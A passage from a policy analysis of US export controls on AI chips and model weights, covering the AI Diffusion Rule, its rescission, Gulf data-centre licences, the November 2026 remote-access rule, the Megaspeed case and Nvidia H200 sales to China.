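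The rule then relaxed the requirement for most buyers, depending on where they were based. The first group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies needed no licence if they signed a promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out for training the most powerful models. The second group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its policy of refusing almost every application for this group.

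Every other country fell into a middle group, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and some close American partners. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) notes that Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union were in it. In the firm's view, Washington did not think these countries controlled advanced chips tightly enough. The limits also applied to companies headquartered in middle-group countries, so a Polish firm could not escape them by building its data centre in Germany.

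### What the middle group could buy

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sold the widely used H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed most of the limits as numbers of chips of about that power.

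| Route for a middle-group country | Most it allowed, in H100 equivalents | What the buyer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer per year | Sign a statement about use |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 | Apply for each order |
| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | 100,000 per country | Have its government align its technology security with Washington's |
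| Approved national operator | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, per company and country | Meet security and end-use conditions |
| Approved operator from an allied country | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | Meet the same conditions and keep most of its chips in allied countries |

According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough for the first route. Chips bought this way did not count towards the country's quota, so thirty universities each buying the maximum could together import more than the 50,000 chips in the second row. The rule mainly affected a few large buyers, such as a national AI company that wanted its own training cluster.

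For a buyer of that kind, accepting the conditions raised the limit from a share of 50,000 chips to as many as 320,000. It still could not catch up with the leading American laboratories, because BIS set the operators' allowance about twelve months behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need and forbade approved operators to train such models in middle-group countries without permission.

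Allied cloud companies had an easier route. One with a million chips worldwide could have put up to 70,000 in a single middle-group country and up to 250,000 across the whole group. Local customers would then have rented computing power from Microsoft or Google instead of owning it. The rule therefore favoured renting, although a government that wanted its own AI industry might have seen that as a drawback.

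### The operators' conditions

An unofficial copy of the regulations, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, lists all the conditions. Many were ordinary security requirements taken from the standard that American agencies use for their own sensitive cloud computing. An outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. Operators that held controlled model weights had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection, so that a thief could not quickly copy all the weights.

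End-use conditions barred operators from letting Chinese military or intelligence bodies use the chips, and from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. Operators had to report every six months how many chips they had and where they were. National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they would verify the location of their chips.

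The rule contained very few safety conditions. Operators had to log how customers used their systems, but no one had to test models for dangerous abilities or install misuse filters. BIS relied on delay instead, reasoning that a staged release would give developers time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest weights spread abroad.

One condition required operators to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on telecoms equipment that American regulators consider a security risk, which includes Huawei's. A buyer therefore could not meet this condition while splitting its orders between Nvidia and Huawei. In early 2025 this would have been a small burden for most data centres, because few outside China used Chinese AI chips. The burden would have grown as those chips improved, and would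 have been greatest for companies that already ran their networks on Huawei equipment.

The rising allowance also gave BIS a way to enforce the conditions. An operator at its limit of 100,000 chips at the end of 2025 could expect another 220,000 by 2027, but BIS could cancel its status if it broke the rules. The operator would have known how many chips it stood to lose, whereas an ordinary chip exporter can only threaten to refuse future orders that the buyer has not yet planned. BIS's threat would have weakened in 2027, when the published schedule ended.

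### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a category BIS labelled 4E091. BIS planned to refuse most applications from buyers outside the allied group. Companies based in allied countries could store such weights in middle-group countries without a licence if the facility met the main security conditions.

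Using a model over the internet did not count as exporting its weights, so a bank in Brazil could keep sending questions to an American chatbot.

BIS also claimed authority over foreign models. If a laboratory outside the United States trained a closed model above the threshold on chips made with American technology, it would need an American licence to send the weights abroad. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this requirement, let alone comply with it.

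The rule used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's ability, because models trained with more computing power have generally performed better. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been ineffective.

This is the reasoning behind the foreign availability test. The formal procedure for that test would not have applied, because BIS issued the weights control on grounds of regional stability, not national security. BIS therefore wrote a separate test of alternatives into the control.

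The first part of that test exempted open weights entirely. BIS knew of no open model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them.

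A developer needed a licence, which it would probably not get, to send a controlled model to one well-guarded company in Poland, but this exemption let it publish the same weights to the whole world, including China, without one. The gap may have mattered little in practice, because few developers would give away a model that had cost so much to train merely to avoid an application. But the control protected a model only as long as its developer wanted to keep the weights secret.

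### When a stronger open model appears

The second part of the test exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If published models improved enough, the threshold would automatically rise above 10²⁶.

Suppose an American company has two closed models. Model A took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and model B took 4 × 10²⁶. At first, matching the best open model would take 0.8 × 10²⁶. Then a laboratory publishes a stronger open model, which would take 2 × 10²⁶ to match, and a year later another, which would take 5 × 10²⁶.

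| Best open model | Operations needed to match it | Control applies above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| After the first release | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled |
| After the second release | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |

Before the first release, the US government would probably have refused the company a licence to sell model A's weights to a buyer in India. Afterwards the company would need no licence, since the buyer could download something at least as good for free. It did not matter who published the open model, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies to export their older models by releasing a better open model.

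The company could have classified its own model without waiting for BIS to change the regulations, according to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. It could have used BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, and it could have asked BIS to confirm the result. The law firm expected some exporters to find the comparison difficult.

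Part of the difficulty came from the wording, because the test compared the computing power used in training and not the models themselves. Training methods improve, so a newer model can match an older one with less computing power. If better methods had let developers match the first open release with only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have risen only to that figure. Model A would have stayed under control even if it was weaker than a model anyone could download. Conversely, a closed model trained very efficiently on 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations could have outperformed every other model without ever being controlled. BIS acknowledged that better measures of ability might appear and promised to consider them.

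Average benchmark scores can also hide the abilities that worried BIS most. A closed model might do worse than the best open one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at planning how to make a pathogen, and the test would have released it from control because its average score was lower.

A separate allowance covered closed models built by further training an open one. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff took the percentage to refer to the training of the most advanced open model. On that reading, if the best open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ of its own and still export the result without a licence. The limit would therefore rise as open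 models were trained with more operations.

Unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s, the control on model weights would have loosened automatically as the buyer's best alternative improved. The rule had no such mechanism for chips. BIS based the quotas on its forecast of how large the leading clusters would be, and they would not have changed until the next annual review even if Huawei had begun selling a chip as good as Nvidia's.

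### From non-enforcement to removal

Gibson Dunn expected most of the rule to survive the change of government because the rule's aims matched those President Trump had set for export controls. The firm advised companies to start planning. Industry and several partner governments protested against the rule. The announcement of its rescission on 13 May 2025 called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

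That announcement left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations while Commerce worked on a new one, and the department told its enforcement staff to ignore the existing rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether this was lawful, and it answered a year after the announcement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can reject them. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step towards a repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet final, but found that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule was final, applied to the whole industry, and was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

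The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, although no one was enforcing it. Exporters had relied on the government's announcement, but the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law, so the firm advised them to keep checking their sales against the rule.

Dropping enforcement also created doubt about an older control that the Trump administration wanted to keep. Since November 2023 the United States had required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule merged this requirement into its worldwide licence requirement, so it was unclear how much of the older control still applied once BIS stopped enforcing the new rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip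 License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had partly suspended its controls on Chinese firms by abandoning the rule. The guidance let companies keep running chips they had already bought, which FDD took as a sign that American firms had sold some of them illegally. In trying to free friendly buyers from conditions, the administration had apparently made it easier for Chinese companies to buy chips abroad.

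Commerce sent a draft of the promised replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. It reportedly also tied large foreign purchases to investment in the United States. An official described the draft as preliminary.

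Unlike the Diffusion Rule's conditions, a demand for investment does not make chips more secure. A guarded data centre is harder to steal from, but a foreign company that builds a factory in Ohio has done nothing to protect the chips it takes home. If the draft had become law, the demand for investment might also have left less room to ask for safeguards, as diplomatic demands can.

On 19 November 2026, a year and a half after it had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS also kept its worldwide claim of control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The interim final rule imposed new licence requirements on several countries and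 on data centres that serve Chinese customers, so the administration had objected to the design of the Diffusion Rule more than to placing conditions on exports.

### Would buyers have gone to China?

Nvidia had opposed the rule from the day BIS announced it, saying it would manipulate the market and undermine American leadership. When the administration dropped it, the company spoke of new jobs and infrastructure built on American products, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). That month, other technology executives told the Senate it was important for the world to use American AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued in February 2025 that the limits would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers, much as many had earlier chosen Huawei's mobile networks.

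Nvidia and Microsoft stood to lose sales, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts but does not make them wrong. Defenders of the rule replied that the comparison with mobile networks failed because Huawei had plenty of network equipment to sell but very few AI chips. Winter-Levy had made a similar judgement before the rule came out.

Official American estimates supported the rule's defenders. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, scored about four-fifths as high as an H100. Even if every chip had been a 910C, Huawei's output would have equalled at most about 160,000 H100s, half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one approved company install in one country by 2027.

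Kessler had no obvious reason to play down Chinese competition, since the administration he worked for had just dropped the rule partly for fear of it, though he did have a reason to show that the remaining controls on China were working. Other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 production.

Nvidia's output was growing too, and its newer chips were more than twice as powerful as the H100. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The 2026 numbers are a company's plan and an analyst's projection from the year before, not counts of chips Huawei made or shipped.

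Huawei's known attempts to export AI chips were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had not sold any there. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, nevertheless cited the announcement as proof that the administration had dropped the rule just in time. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not reached a final deal. An order of 3,000 chips is less than a tenth of what an approved operator could have bought from Nvidia in early 2025.

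In 2025, and probably in 2026, a large buyer that refused American terms could not have replaced its Nvidia order with Chinese chips. By the criteria of the foreign availability test, the Chinese chips came fairly close on quality but fell far short on quantity. The buyer would also have had to adapt its software, since most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips. And it would have had to compete for Ascend chips with China's own companies, which could not freely buy Nvidia's best products.

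The critics' case is stronger over the longer term. The rule's published quotas ended in 2027, but a data centre or a national AI programme lasts much longer. A government that expected Washington to tighten the limits might have begun financing a Chinese alternative years before it could buy one in bulk. Saudi Arabia was already investing in Chinese AI companies in 2024, when it faced milder restrictions. Buyers could also have used Chinese models without importing Chinese chips, because open-weight models run on hardware the buyer already has.

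The critics' argument fits some parts of the rule better than others. The rule offered companies willing to meet its conditions several years of growing supply, which they would have given up by switching to Huawei. But a company that could not qualify, in a country that had used its quota, could not have bought another large shipment of American chips on any terms. Its position would have been like that of the governments that could not get American armed drones and bought Chinese ones. Huawei could have won that customer without matching Nvidia, as long as it had chips to spare.

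BIS never enforced the rule, so its history does not show how buyers would have responded to the conditions. Finding out would have required a year or two of data on how many middle-group companies applied for approved status and where the others bought their chips. The US government gave up the conditions because companies feared losing sales, partner countries objected to the limits, and a new administration accepted their argument before any of the limits applied.

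## Licences for data centres in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Brazil

After it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with large chip buyers one at a time. It could do this in the Gulf because, since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to several dozen countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Burga attributes the choice of countries to worries about national security and the spread of missile technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were not on the list, so in practice most companies there could buy American chips without a licence until November 2026.

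BIS had also opened a pre-approval scheme to AI data centres in 2024. Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) that an operator might have to describe its customers and security measures, and that its government had to give Washington assurances about the technology. The Gulf deals also combine a company's promises with its government's.

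### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

In December 2023 Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Emirati company G42, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. In consultation with the US and UAE governments, the two companies also drew up and signed an assurance agreement that committed them to the secure, trusted and responsible development of AI.

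The companies described this agreement but did not publish it. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which could lead to the seizure of G42's assets in many countries. Most exporters can only withhold future sales after a breach, but Microsoft could also claim money if it were willing to penalise a company it partly owned.

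G42's decision to give up Huawei equipment also increased American leverage over it. While G42 still had that equipment, it would accept conditions with a burden of up to *g* − *s*, the capability gap minus the switching cost. Once it had moved, returning to Huawei would mean bearing the switching cost again, so the limit became *g* + *s*. With a capability gap of 20 and a switching cost of 8, the limit rises from 12 to 28. A buyer that foresees this will want firm promises of supply before it switches. G42 had a powerful partner but no guarantee of supply, and the partner was soon complaining about slow licences.

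Microsoft received licences before G42 did. It said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. It had obtained licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Those chips went to Microsoft's own data centres, so Emirati customers got computing power that an American company controlled.

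### The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The UAE could therefore have imported ten times its ordinary three-year quota under the Diffusion Rule in a single year.

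Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, the same week. Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced large orders from Nvidia and AMD. Neither it nor G42 could take delivery without licences, which took another six months. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as powerful as the H100, so that equals at least 70,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national operator install 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, so the individual deal did not clearly give G42 more chips than the worldwide rule would have.

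| Deal | What the buyer accepted | What the parties did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Removal of Chinese equipment, and safeguards worked out with both governments | The assurance agreement |
| US–UAE campus, May 2025 | Closer alignment with American security rules, protection against diversion, and investment in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE | The full terms and the number of chips |
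| G42's licence, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The requirements themselves |
| Humain's licence, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The requirements themselves |

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, also said that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. This was a real concession, because Saudi Arabia had been investing in Chinese AI companies only a year earlier, though Huawei had few chips to export. The UAE had resisted similar American concerns about its national telephone network during the F-35 talks, but G42 only had to replace its own equipment.

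Officials can adapt each deal to the buyer, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the result. A rival buyer cannot tell what it would have to accept to get the same number of chips, and members of Congress cannot easily check whether G42 has met its reporting duties. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, specified the guards and alarm response times.

### The American AI Exports Program

An executive order of July 2025 also created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, applications and security measures for the models and systems. American officials can then help with financing and diplomacy. A government that accepts a package would find it much harder to replace one part later, so the programme could raise *s* for its customers without any conditions in their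 contracts.

Many governments are wary of that dependence. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign" AI projects, meant to give them control over the technology they use. He says distrust of American companies and the American government is a leading reason. That distrust reduces *g*, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s.

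The administration has also contradicted itself. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries because China would otherwise take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put them there, gave no details, and said he had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, this policy would have ended both the exports programme and the Abu Dhabi campus.

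### The rule of November 2026

BIS had long treated renting out computing power as outside the export rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence for the service.

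The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricted this business. BIS set out two new licence requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The first covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their local subsidiaries. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it saw less danger in them.

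The second licence requirement covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries do not need this licence if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian firm that wants to own a cluster must therefore wait for approval, while Microsoft or Google can build one nearby and rent it out. The Diffusion Rule would have favoured a similar arrangement. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs the first kind of licence if it serves Chinese customers on a large scale.

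The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions, stricter licensing and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives host governments their own reason to police the buyers.

### How much computing power a Chinese customer can rent

BIS set the threshold for a "significant volume" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Diffusion Rule's measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals roughly 760 H100s, or fewer than 380 of Nvidia's newer chips. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import 1,700 H100s a year.

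A cluster of 12 million TPP is too small to train the largest models quickly. At 16 bits per number, it performs 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, it would take more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that BIS once used for its control on model weights. A training run a tenth as large would take about five months. The limit therefore slows a Chinese developer's training without stopping it, and leaves plenty of computing power for running finished models.

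A developer might try to rent 700 chips at each of several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are connected to share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Computers training one model together have to exchange data constantly, so sites that pooled their chips for a single training run would probably be counted together. Unconnected sites could still each train a smaller model or answer users' questions.

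The requirement also applies when a data centre's customers change. Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s starts by serving European banks, then rents 3,000 chips to a company from Shenzhen. The operator now needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Without one, it has to cut the Chinese company's share to about 760 chips, which frees about 2,240, or 22% of its capacity. The operator loses almost nothing if other customers rent those chips at the same price, but more than a fifth of its rental income if nobody does.

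Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one may face "future export restrictions". That threat is strong while operators need to buy new generations of Nvidia's chips, but it would weaken if Huawei could supply the operators instead.

Some of this may change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have a reasonable complaint if BIS now called its old contracts illegal.

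### How buyers and governments responded

Nvidia warned its customers that they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Investors in Malaysian data centres expected the new US rule to hurt. Shares in one contractor, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported. Falls within a single day can reverse quickly, so they are better evidence of alarm than of lost business.

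Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 18 November, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the restrictions on services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Singapore said it was reviewing the US rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). China called the controls "economic coercion".

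Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the Malaysian parliament on 1 December that he was willing to let Washington require American companies that make chips in Malaysia to export them only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the American terms if it wanted its semiconductor and electronics industries to advance.

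Anwar was talking mainly about factories, and BIS was regulating data centres, so his answer does not show that Malaysia rejected any part of the rule. It does show which conditions Malaysia finds hard to accept. American companies bring Malaysia technology and investment, including a $15 billion Google project, so restrictions on their exports do it little harm if the companies stay. If Malaysia excluded Chinese investors, it would lose a second source of money and a good relationship with its powerful neighbour.

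Malaysia's quick agreement is consistent with a wide capability gap between American and Chinese chips. Chinese suppliers could not have replaced the American chips in bulk, and Malaysian operators had already built their businesses around Nvidia. Refusing would have gained the government little and put a large semiconductor trade with the United States at risk. But the government accepted the condition within days of learning about it, well before operators had lost any Chinese customers. It will be clearer after the February deadline whether the operators comply.

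### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, after identifying a possible diversion of chips. The department requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents checked a site in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

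On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, at least 22 months after the case opened and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Suppliers need a licence to send the listed firms any item under American export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that a diversion had taken place.

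Megaspeed says its business was lawful (*US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, The Straits Times, 2026). The American and Singaporean investigations were still open when Liang described the listing in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Some of the delay may have been necessary, since prosecutors often need time to build a case. Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

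The case also shows why the rental loophole made investigation harder. Before November 2026, it could be legal for a Chinese company to use a chip over the internet if the chip stayed in Singapore, whereas shipping the same chip to Shenzhen is diversion. An investigator who finds only that a cloud company has Chinese customers cannot tell which has happened without inspecting the machines.

Malaysia has ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted firms. Johari told parliament that officials could do little more because they did not know who was importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He proposed that Washington supply a list of Nvidia's customers, and his government would then track shipments in a public registry.

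Exporters' licence applications and reports will give BIS much of this information from now on. They will not cover the chips that entered Malaysia before the rule, when most sales needed no licence. Nvidia may know who first bought those chips, but it has no record of a later resale unless someone reports it.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could detect illegal diversion. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

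The mechanism could be outside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill's options include inspections of data centres, statements by the companies that own the chips, and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose any one of them. If it chose inspections, they would only have to be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, prefers random or short-notice visits. Nuclear inspectors' experience supports this, since Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who kept to the sites it had declared.

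The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment when MIT Technology Review asked about the conversation. Foster's support for the bill is a reason for some caution, but his account agrees with Burga's view that the most advanced chips already have the functions needed to time a signal.

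Even a feasible check could fail by mistake and lead BIS to block the buyer's next order, and some foreign governments will distrust any chip that reports to an American server. Burga proposed making the condition optional. Under his plan, a company in a high-risk country could import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. A buyer that objected to tracking could still apply for an ordinary licence. His list of high-risk countries included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS later singled out too, but not Brazil.

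By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act had not become law. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. His support makes it more likely that the defence bill will include some chip measures, but it does not guarantee that location tracking will be among them.

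Even a perfect location check would address only half of the problem that BIS described in November. It would correctly place a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, while a company in Beijing was renting it. To enforce the 12-million limit, BIS has to learn who the customers are, who owns them and how much capacity each uses. For now it relies mainly on the operators, who must investigate their own customers and may lose income by reporting what they find.

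### Security without model safety

The published terms of these deals and rules are almost all security and end-use conditions. G42 and Humain must protect their chips and report on them. Operators in Malaysia must keep out blacklisted firms and limit what they rent to Chinese companies. None of the published terms requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, install a misuse filter or report an accident involving an AI system.

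The closest exception is the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, which includes a commitment to responsible AI. The text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether that commitment obliges G42 to do anything specific, such as testing a model before release, or what would count as a breach. The unpublished requirements in the 2025 licences might also mention model safety, but the Commerce Department described them only as security and reporting requirements.

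G42 has made more specific safety promises elsewhere. In May 2024 it joined Microsoft, OpenAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu and other companies in signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. In February 2025 it published a framework for assessing the risks of its most advanced models. These promises apply whether or not G42 receives more American chips, and the US government has not said it would withhold chips if G42 broke them.

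Some safety measures reach the Gulf without being written into an export deal. If an American company hosts its own model on the Abu Dhabi campus, it can use the same misuse filters there as it does at home. Those filters cover only customers who choose that model. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, an open-weight model built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42 had given up Chinese hardware to obtain American chips, but it was still free to build on Chinese models and to publish the results for anyone to run.

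A licence could contain a safety condition, and the November rule makes such a condition easier to enforce. Operators now have to find out who uses large amounts of computing power, which a regulator would need to know before asking whether a customer had tested its model. The main obstacle is that BIS checks only customers linked to embargoed countries, so a Brazilian or Emirati company can train a model on the same chips without anyone asking how it will behave.

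## Nvidia's H200 in China

The Gulf companies had to wait for Washington to release the American chips they wanted. In 2026, Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government stopped most of the purchases.

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It was no longer Nvidia's best chip on 8 December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. But it had over six times the processing power of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The US government was to receive 25% of the revenue. Supporters of the sale, including Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, expected it to earn money for Nvidia and the government and to keep Chinese developers dependent on American software, as Wang and Delach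 explain in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*

### What the United States asked for

BIS published its terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It had previously presumed it should refuse any application to send such a chip to China. It would now consider applications case by case for chips below limits on processing power and memory speed, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter had to certify that the sale met a list of conditions. Trump had added a 25% tariff on 14 January.

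| Condition | What it required | What it would have cost a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | A licence, which BIS could refuse | Delay and uncertainty |
| Volume cap | Sales to China and Macau of at most half the computing power that US customers had bought in the same chip | A smaller order than it wanted |
| Priority for American buyers | Evidence that the sale would not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them | A later delivery |
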